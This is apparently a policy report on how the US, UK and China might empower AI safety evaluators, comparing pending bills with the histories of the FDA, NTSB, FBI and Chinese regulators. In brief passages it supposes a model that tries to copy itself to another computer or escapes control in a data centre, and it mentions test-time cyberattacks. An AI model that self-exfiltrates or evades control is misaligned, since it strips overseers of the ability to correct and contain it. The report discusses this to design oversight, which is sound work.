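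*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the bill would produce an "unprepared, underpowered office". It also points out that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the office would need Congress to bring them under the law.

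Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which also uses outside evaluators and a 72-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend one. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but the department would have to prove a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the danger was still developing.

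### Borrowed powers and the Fable 5 order

The Commerce Department used existing law to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Asia Society reports that the department relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which control the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Under these rules, giving a foreign national certain technology inside the United States can count as an export, which probably explains why the order applied to foreign nationals.

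The restriction ended after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic had satisfied the department. The company had a strong reason to act quickly, because a global online service loses many customers under a nationality rule and cannot easily verify the nationality of the rest.

Export law works quickly and frightens companies, but it is poorly suited to catastrophic risk. It concerns who receives a technology, so it barely covers a model that escapes control in its developer's own data centre or an American who wants to build a weapon. The Fable 5 order also came without a published standard, which gives other developers a reason to show officials less.

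A company would find such an order hard to fight because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the court review that applies to other agencies. The exemption equally helps officials facing a real emergency and officials with a grudge against a particular company.

Asia Society notes that the order may also have pushed foreign companies and governments to consider Chinese open-source models, which Washington could not switch off in the same way. If so, a restriction intended to reduce misuse abroad could move some users to models with weaker safeguards.

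The FRONTIER Act would largely close this route by making its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could presumably still use export controls for another reason, such as espionage, and officials might be tempted to describe a safety worry in those terms.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give an existing agency, the Department of Homeland Security, a new power to order covered companies to slow or shut down their AI systems. The companies would have to report certain incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut down their systems. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026).

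The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face, but it probably would not have covered that attack. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to other people. The attack began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

### Promises without legal force

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. If the auditor found a problem, it could tell the board, but the board could still launch the model.

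Anthropic had gone further on 12 September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. These embedded evaluators could in principle watch a model during training and see how the company uses it internally. Neither British nor American law gives a safety institute that access, and a tester who arrives a month before launch would miss most of the training and internal use.

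These arrangements can begin while a legislature is still debating definitions. Lawmakers could also learn from them what access an evaluator needs, and a company that has already given evaluators access has less reason to call a similar legal duty impossible.

But the company can limit this access or end it. Halyard would pay a daily penalty under the FRONTIER Act for shutting out its verifier, whereas under a pledge it would suffer bad publicity. A regulator might accuse Halyard of deceiving the public if it claimed to have embedded evaluators while secretly excluding them, but Halyard could avoid that charge by announcing that the programme had ended.

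### Getting a law through Congress and the courts

The American proposals disagree about who should have the power to stop a model.

| Proposal | Who examines the model or reports the danger | Who could stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | CAISI, if the developer agrees | Nobody |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The NSA, through recommendations that a developer must usually follow |
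| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | The commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer, by reporting an incident | The Department of Homeland Security |

None of these proposals would let CAISI stop a model. Even if Congress passed them all, CAISI's evaluators would probably still be advisers to someone else.

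None of the four bills had become law by early December. Any bill not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress will be friendlier to them. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

Democrats still can't pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so they would have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. His June order ruled out compulsory licensing, so he may well veto anything resembling it. A bill that lets CAISI test willing companies would be much easier to pass than one that lets it hold back a launch.

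The argument over state laws may be harder to settle than the one over testing. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's summary lists the Illinois, California and New York laws as targets. Companies would follow one set of rules instead of several, but states would lose existing protections in exchange for a federal office that does not yet exist.

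Critics made the same complaint about the Great American AI Act, the June draft that the bill grew out of. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged it harmful overall because it would override so much state law. The draft also included a plan for CAISI, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces to an older bipartisan bill, so the dispute over state law was also delaying help for the evaluators.

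In November Trahan proposed overriding only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed, and Lau and colleagues cite a report that she might go ahead without him. That would please the states but could lose her the Republican votes that a bill needs in the Senate. Zhang and colleagues point out that state laws generally stand unless Congress overrides them, regardless of any executive order. So if a federal bill fails, the Illinois audits would stay in place.

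Not all developers oppose regulation, as Anthropic's draft shows, but they try to influence who can give them orders. Asia Society expects many in the industry to resist even the voluntary classified tests, partly because a voluntary review can look like the start of a licensing system. A company can publicly support audits while asking for a high threshold, a narrow definition of danger and a judge's approval for every restriction. Each request may be reasonable, but together they could mean the law almost never applies.

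Courts could also delay a restriction. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer an expedited hearing, where the commerce secretary would have to justify the order, and then a review in the federal courts in Washington. Evaluators would need to keep careful records and explain their methods to people who have never tested a model. A model that completes a cyberattack in one of ten attempts may alarm a specialist, but Halyard's lawyers would argue that the nine failures count in its favour.

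Developers will be more guarded with anyone whose findings can produce such an order. H.R. 9363 is meant to preserve their trust by preventing regulators from using what developers share, while the Commons committee tries to preserve it by keeping UK AISI separate from the regulator. The British design is more useful for preventing a catastrophe because it lets a dangerous finding lead to action. But Halyard's engineers would know that the institute's evidence was going to the regulator, so they would speak less freely than they do now, even if the two bodies were separate. The committee's answer is to give the British state a legal right to see the model, so that testing no longer depends on the engineers' goodwill.

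## What happened when earlier regulators were given new tasks or powers?

American government chemists analysed food and drugs for decades before Congress let them keep a dangerous medicine off the market. Today's safety institutes resemble those chemists, since they have skill but little power. When the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) took on a new mission after September 2001, it already had legal powers and thousands of agents, but more than a decade later it was still struggling to build the analysis that mission required. CAC is closer to the FBI, because it has power but little record of testing for catastrophic risk.

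The table sets these two cases beside three others.

| Case | What existed before | What triggered the change | How long it took | Hardest part to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration | A government laboratory, with power over labels from 1906 | Deaths from an untested medicine in 1937 | 32 years from the first law to review of new drugs | Legal authority |
| US National Transportation Safety Board | Crash investigators inside other agencies | A reorganisation in 1967, then worries about conflicts of interest | 8 years from creation to full independence | Independence (it never gained power to regulate) |
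| FBI | Agents, legal powers and 56 field offices | The attacks of 11 September 2001 | Unfinished in 2015 | Skilled analysts and working computer systems |
| China's emergency management | Separate arrangements for separate hazards | The SARS epidemic of 2003 | Weeks to a first regulation, four years to a general law | Early reporting of bad news |
| China's drug regulator | Power to approve medicines | A bribery scandal that reached court in 2007 | Seven years under the director whom the court convicted | Honest, independent checks |

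### Few cases, and mostly after disasters

These five cases can't establish a rule, and they weren't chosen at random. Auditors and historians write most about agencies whose change of role went wrong or followed a scandal, so it is easy to miss a regulator that took on a new task and did it well. The evidence is also more detailed for some cases than for others. American inspectors published audits of the FBI with yearly hiring figures, whereas the Chinese drug scandal is known abroad mainly through reports of a trial.

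The bigger difficulty is that three of the changes followed large numbers of deaths. The 1937 poisonings, the September 11 attacks and SARS all met the threshold that Zhang and colleagues use for an AI catastrophe, which is dozens of casualties. A regulator meant to prevent the first AI catastrophe would need lawmakers' support before one happens, so these cases probably make conversion look faster than it would be for AI. Smaller incidents create some pressure, but by early December Congress had not passed the AI Kill Switch Act, which followed the attack on Hugging Face.

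### The chemists who waited for a law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began as a laboratory. Wallace Janssen, its information chief until 1966, traced it to 1862, when the first chemist of the new Department of Agriculture began analysing food, soil and fertiliser. In an early project, the department examined whether adding sugar to grape juice to make wine was adulteration, and concluded that it was not.

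The laboratory, by then called the Bureau of Chemistry, did not gain legal power for another 44 years. According to FDA's *Part I*, a chapter of the agency's official history, members of Congress had introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills since 1879 when an outcry over filthy meat-packing plants led Congress to pass one in 1906. The new law let the government seize unlawful products and prosecute their makers, and it made the bureau responsible for enforcement. But it mostly regulated labels, and a company could still sell a new drug without showing that it was safe.

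Enforcing the law brought the chemists new opponents. The bureau's chief, Harvey Wiley, thought most chemical additives in food were unnecessary, and he clashed with the agriculture secretary over them. In 1907 the secretary set up a board to decide enforcement policy. A board of scientists, created the next year, undercut Wiley's authority on additives. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover false claims that a drug could cure disease. Congress extended the law to such claims a year later, but the bureau had to prove that the seller intended to defraud, and it lost several cases against what the FDA calls "egregious products".

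A safety institute with legal powers could face similar treatment. Halyard, the hypothetical American developer, has no reason today to attack a test it can ignore. If the test could stop a launch, Halyard would hire experts to dispute it, and a minister under pressure might appoint a rival panel.

In 1933 the FDA asked for a new law. Industry and advertisers opposed the first bill so fiercely that the FDA calls it "a legislative disaster". Officials exhibited harmful products that were legal to sell, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a radium tonic. The exhibition helped win support, but Congress had still not passed a bill four years later.

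In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poison related to antifreeze. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995), a medical history, puts the deaths at 105, and the FDA puts them at 107. The government could seize the product only because its label was wrong. EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* explains that an "elixir" normally contains alcohol, and this one had none. If the company had called it a "solution", officials could not have seized it.

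Nearly all of the FDA's field force, 239 inspectors and chemists, went looking for the medicine. Searchers recovered 234 gallons and one pint of the 240 gallons distributed, or almost 98 percent. Patients had already drunk the rest, less than six gallons, and more than 100 of them died. No recall of an open-weight model could be as effective once people had copied it.

President Roosevelt signed the new law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths became public. FDA's *Part II* says it "mandated pre-market approval of all new drugs", which is slightly too strong. A manufacturer had to send the agency evidence of safety before selling a drug, but if officials did not object in time, the application took effect automatically. Congress did not require the agency's explicit approval until 1962. The American AI Security Act contains the same kind of default as the 1938 law.

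Congress could act so quickly in 1938 because much of the work was already done. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the two sides had settled most of their arguments over the bill by 1937. The agency also had chemists who could judge an application. This is the best reason to fund AI evaluators and draft AI laws that have no immediate chance of passing. The precedent is also discouraging, because five years of argument, a detailed bill and a room full of dangerous products had not been enough to pass the law without the deaths.

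### Investigators who never became regulators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends safety changes, which regulators and companies may reject. It has never had the power to regulate airlines or to impose its recommendations on them.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) started with staff who already knew how to investigate crashes. NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* starts in 1926, when Congress told the Commerce Department to investigate aircraft accidents. In 1940 that work passed to a bureau of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also regulated airlines. When the NTSB opened in 1967, its first 185 employees came from that bureau, according to State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives*.

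The NTSB took longer to become independent. It was at first part of the Department of Transportation, whose rules and inspectors might have contributed to an accident. In 1974 Congress decided that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies, according to the NTSB, and the board left the department in April 1975. CAC would have the same conflict of interest if it investigated a disaster involving a model it had approved.

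By 2007 the NTSB, with fewer than 400 employees, had issued some 12,600 recommendations, and recipients had accepted 82 percent of them on average (NTSB 2007, press release). That is an impressive rate for a body that can't punish a refusal. But the other 18 percent is nearly 2,300 recommendations, and the average counts a new warning label the same as an aircraft redesign. Lawrence Journal-World's *Transportation safety board urges changes but can't require them* lists cost, dislike of regulation and a lack of public pressure among the reasons recommendations stall. Those are also the most likely reasons for a developer to reject expensive advice from UK AISI.

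The NTSB is weaker than a regulator but much stronger than either safety institute. It can subpoena evidence, so an airline can't deny it access to the wreckage. The transportation secretary must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. Parliament or Congress could give an institute these two powers, compulsory access and a right to a reply, without letting it license or fine anyone. H.R. 9363, the bill on CAISI's legal status, includes neither power.

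The board's record also depends on other agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration can turn a recommendation into a binding rule, while CAISI has no AI regulator to persuade. Accident investigators also learn from crashes, which are terrible but limited, and the lessons from each one make the next less likely. A catastrophic-risk institute has to persuade people before there is a disaster to investigate.

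### The FBI's unfinished turn to prevention

Before 2001 the FBI was very good at solving terrorist crimes. Within days of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, its agents traced a piece of the truck to a rental company and arrested the man who had rented it when he came back for his deposit. The 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* describes the investigation as superb but argues that it did some harm, because it gave the impression that the police and the courts could cope with terrorism. Chinese officials could similarly assume that a registration system that reliably catches political content can also handle catastrophic AI risk.

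The FBI rewarded arrests and convictions, so an agent who spent a year on intelligence that never led to a trial did little for his career. In 1998 the bureau made national and economic security, including counterterrorism, its top priority, yet in 2000 it still had twice as many agents working on drugs as on terrorism. CAC's officials face a similar temptation to favor content removal over safety testing, because they can count the illegal content a campaign removes but not the catastrophes a test prevents.

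The September 11 attacks changed the FBI's mission immediately, but the bureau took years to hire the staff for it. It needed intelligence analysts, who piece together information from many cases to spot a threat. A year after the attacks it had 1,012 of them, 11 fewer than before. By September 2006 the number had more than doubled to 2,174, still 400 fewer than the bureau had money for, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Hire, Train* (2007).

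There were plenty of applicants, with more than 11,000 in one 2005 recruitment drive. The delay came from choosing recruits and checking their backgrounds. By 2006, this took an average of 217 days from the closing date for applications to the first day at work.

The bureau also filled analyst posts from inside. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Hire, Train, and Retain Intelligence* (2005), three-quarters of the new analysts in field offices were transfers from other FBI jobs. Across the bureau, the largest groups of transfers came from investigative support and clerical and administrative work. Some 22 percent of the transfers had advanced degrees, compared with 56 percent of outside recruits. A degree is a crude measure of ability, and some transfers probably knew the bureau's cases better than any newcomer.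 Still, if CAC were ordered to test for biological risks, it could likewise fill the posts by giving its content reviewers a new title.

New analysts then had to work with agents who did not always see the need for them. The auditors interviewed 60 of these analysts for the 2007 report. Of those, 80 percent said agents misunderstood their role at least some of the time, and 55 percent said basic training had not prepared them for the job.

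The FBI took even longer to get a working electronic case system. It started building one in June 2001, spent $170 million on it and gave up in March 2005, with agents still relying on paper files. The replacement, Sentinel, was due in December 2009 but didn't come into use until July 2012, almost 11 years after the September 11 attacks. In a survey by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, only 42 percent of respondents who had searched Sentinel said they often found what they needed.

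Later reviews found progress but also the same weakness. Computer attacks had become a major part of the bureau's work, but Federal News Radio's *IG* (2011) reported that one in three agents investigating intrusions that threatened national security lacked the necessary technical skills. *The FBI* (Hoffman, Meese and Roemer, 2015), a review ordered by Congress, concluded that the bureau had built a framework for intelligence but "continues to lag in capability" and still did not treat its analysts' work as a profession.

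Those findings should carry somewhat less weight because auditors look for faults. Hoffman and his colleagues also thought that the reforms of those years had arguably helped prevent another attack on the same scale. The FBI disputed part of the earlier criticism, saying that it had asked for more analysts before 2001 and that the Justice Department had refused.

An AI regulator would need far fewer people than the FBI, which was trying to find thousands of analysts. A few dozen good evaluators would transform CAISI. But the FBI had many qualified applicants to choose from, while an AI regulator has to compete for people who can test frontier models with the companies that build them. Money and political backing, which the FBI had in abundance after 2001, would help but might not be enough.

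The FBI's history shows that an American security agency can turn its powers against dissent, as some fear China would do with safety powers. From 1956 to 1971 the bureau ran a covert programme against domestic organisations and, eventually, dissidents, and it spied on Martin Luther King. Journalists and congressional committees exposed the abuses, which led the attorney general to issue guidelines in 1976 to restrain domestic intelligence work. Chinese journalists and legislators have no comparable freedom to investigate CAC.

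### China's emergency system after SARS

China also rebuilt a system of oversight after a disaster, and it began much sooner than Congress did with drugs. Before 2003 it had separate laws for floods, earthquakes and infectious diseases, but no general law on emergencies. SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, appeared in Guangdong in late 2002, and officials played down its spread for months. In April 2003 the leadership dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing.

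The State Council issued a regulation on public health emergencies the next month. In 2004 the health authorities introduced an online system that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to the national level, so that local officials would find it harder to withhold bad news. A national emergency plan followed in 2006. In August 2007 the legislature passed the Emergency Response Law, whose four phases TC260 later borrowed for its guidelines on AI incidents.

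Regulators had rules, a reporting system and a plan in place before the general law existed, so China could probably start testing AI for dangerous capabilities without waiting for an AI law. Its leaders would have to want this testing as much as they wanted to prevent another SARS outbreak.

Getting people to report bad news early was harder than writing any of these documents. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about patients with a SARS-like illness. Less than three weeks later, the authorities sealed off the city of about 11 million people. They could mobilise on an enormous scale once national leaders accepted the danger, but the reporting system had not removed the local pressure to keep quiet. The record is mixed, since China was much more open about a new strain of bird flu in 2013.

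AI developers and provincial officials would have similar reasons to stay silent. Suppose Redleaf, the hypothetical Guangzhou company, finds that its model has tried to copy itself to another computer. Reporting this could delay Redleaf's launch, and the provincial office that coached it through registration would have to explain the failure to Beijing. A direct line to the central CAC would help only if an engineer could use it without being punished for a false alarm.

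### Approval without independent checks

Companies already needed approval from China's drug regulator to sell a new medicine, a power that American chemists waited decades for. Zheng Xiaoyu ran the agency from 1998 to 2005, and in May 2007 a Beijing court convicted him of dereliction of duty and taking bribes worth about $850,000. China executed him that July after the courts rejected his appeal, as JURIST's *China executes former drug safety commissioner for taking bribes* (2007) reports.

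During his tenure the agency approved six medicines that turned out to be fake. Their makers had used falsified documents, according to Chinese state media reports cited by the Taipei Times (2007), and one antibiotic killed at least 10 people. The approvals were worse than useless because they gave patients and doctors reason to trust the fake medicines.

The case is stronger evidence about corruption and forged paperwork than about missing expertise, since the trial did not establish that the agency lacked scientists. Asia Death Penalty (2007), a blog relaying a report by the state news agency Xinhua, says that Zheng broke the regulator's own procedures for reporting and deciding on approvals. Skilled reviewers can't protect anyone if their director ignores them. Others were also involved in the scandal, and Mother Jones (2007) puts the total at 31 or more people.

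Expertise would still have mattered, because an honest official cannot detect a good forgery just by reading the file, but a laboratory might detect it by testing the medicine. The American system of 1938 also relied on evidence from manufacturers, so a regulator can work from company data if its staff can question the data and are free to say no.

CAC's current registration process has a safeguard of this kind, because officials try the chatbot themselves. If they had no specialists to test whether Redleaf's model could help someone make a pathogen, the safeguard would disappear for the most dangerous part of the application. Redleaf could then choose an easy test and report the result truthfully, without having to bribe anyone.

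Severe punishment is a poor substitute for checking approvals. Zheng's execution may have frightened other officials out of taking bribes, but it also gave anyone who had approved a bad drug a strong reason to hide it. Fake medicines make patients ill soon enough for doctors to notice, whereas a badly tested AI model might cause no visible harm for years, so CAC would need a way to catch a bad approval from the file alone. For example, an outside laboratory could lodge its original results with a second agency before CAC decides. An official who wanted to approve a dangerous model would then have to overrule a written finding he could not change.
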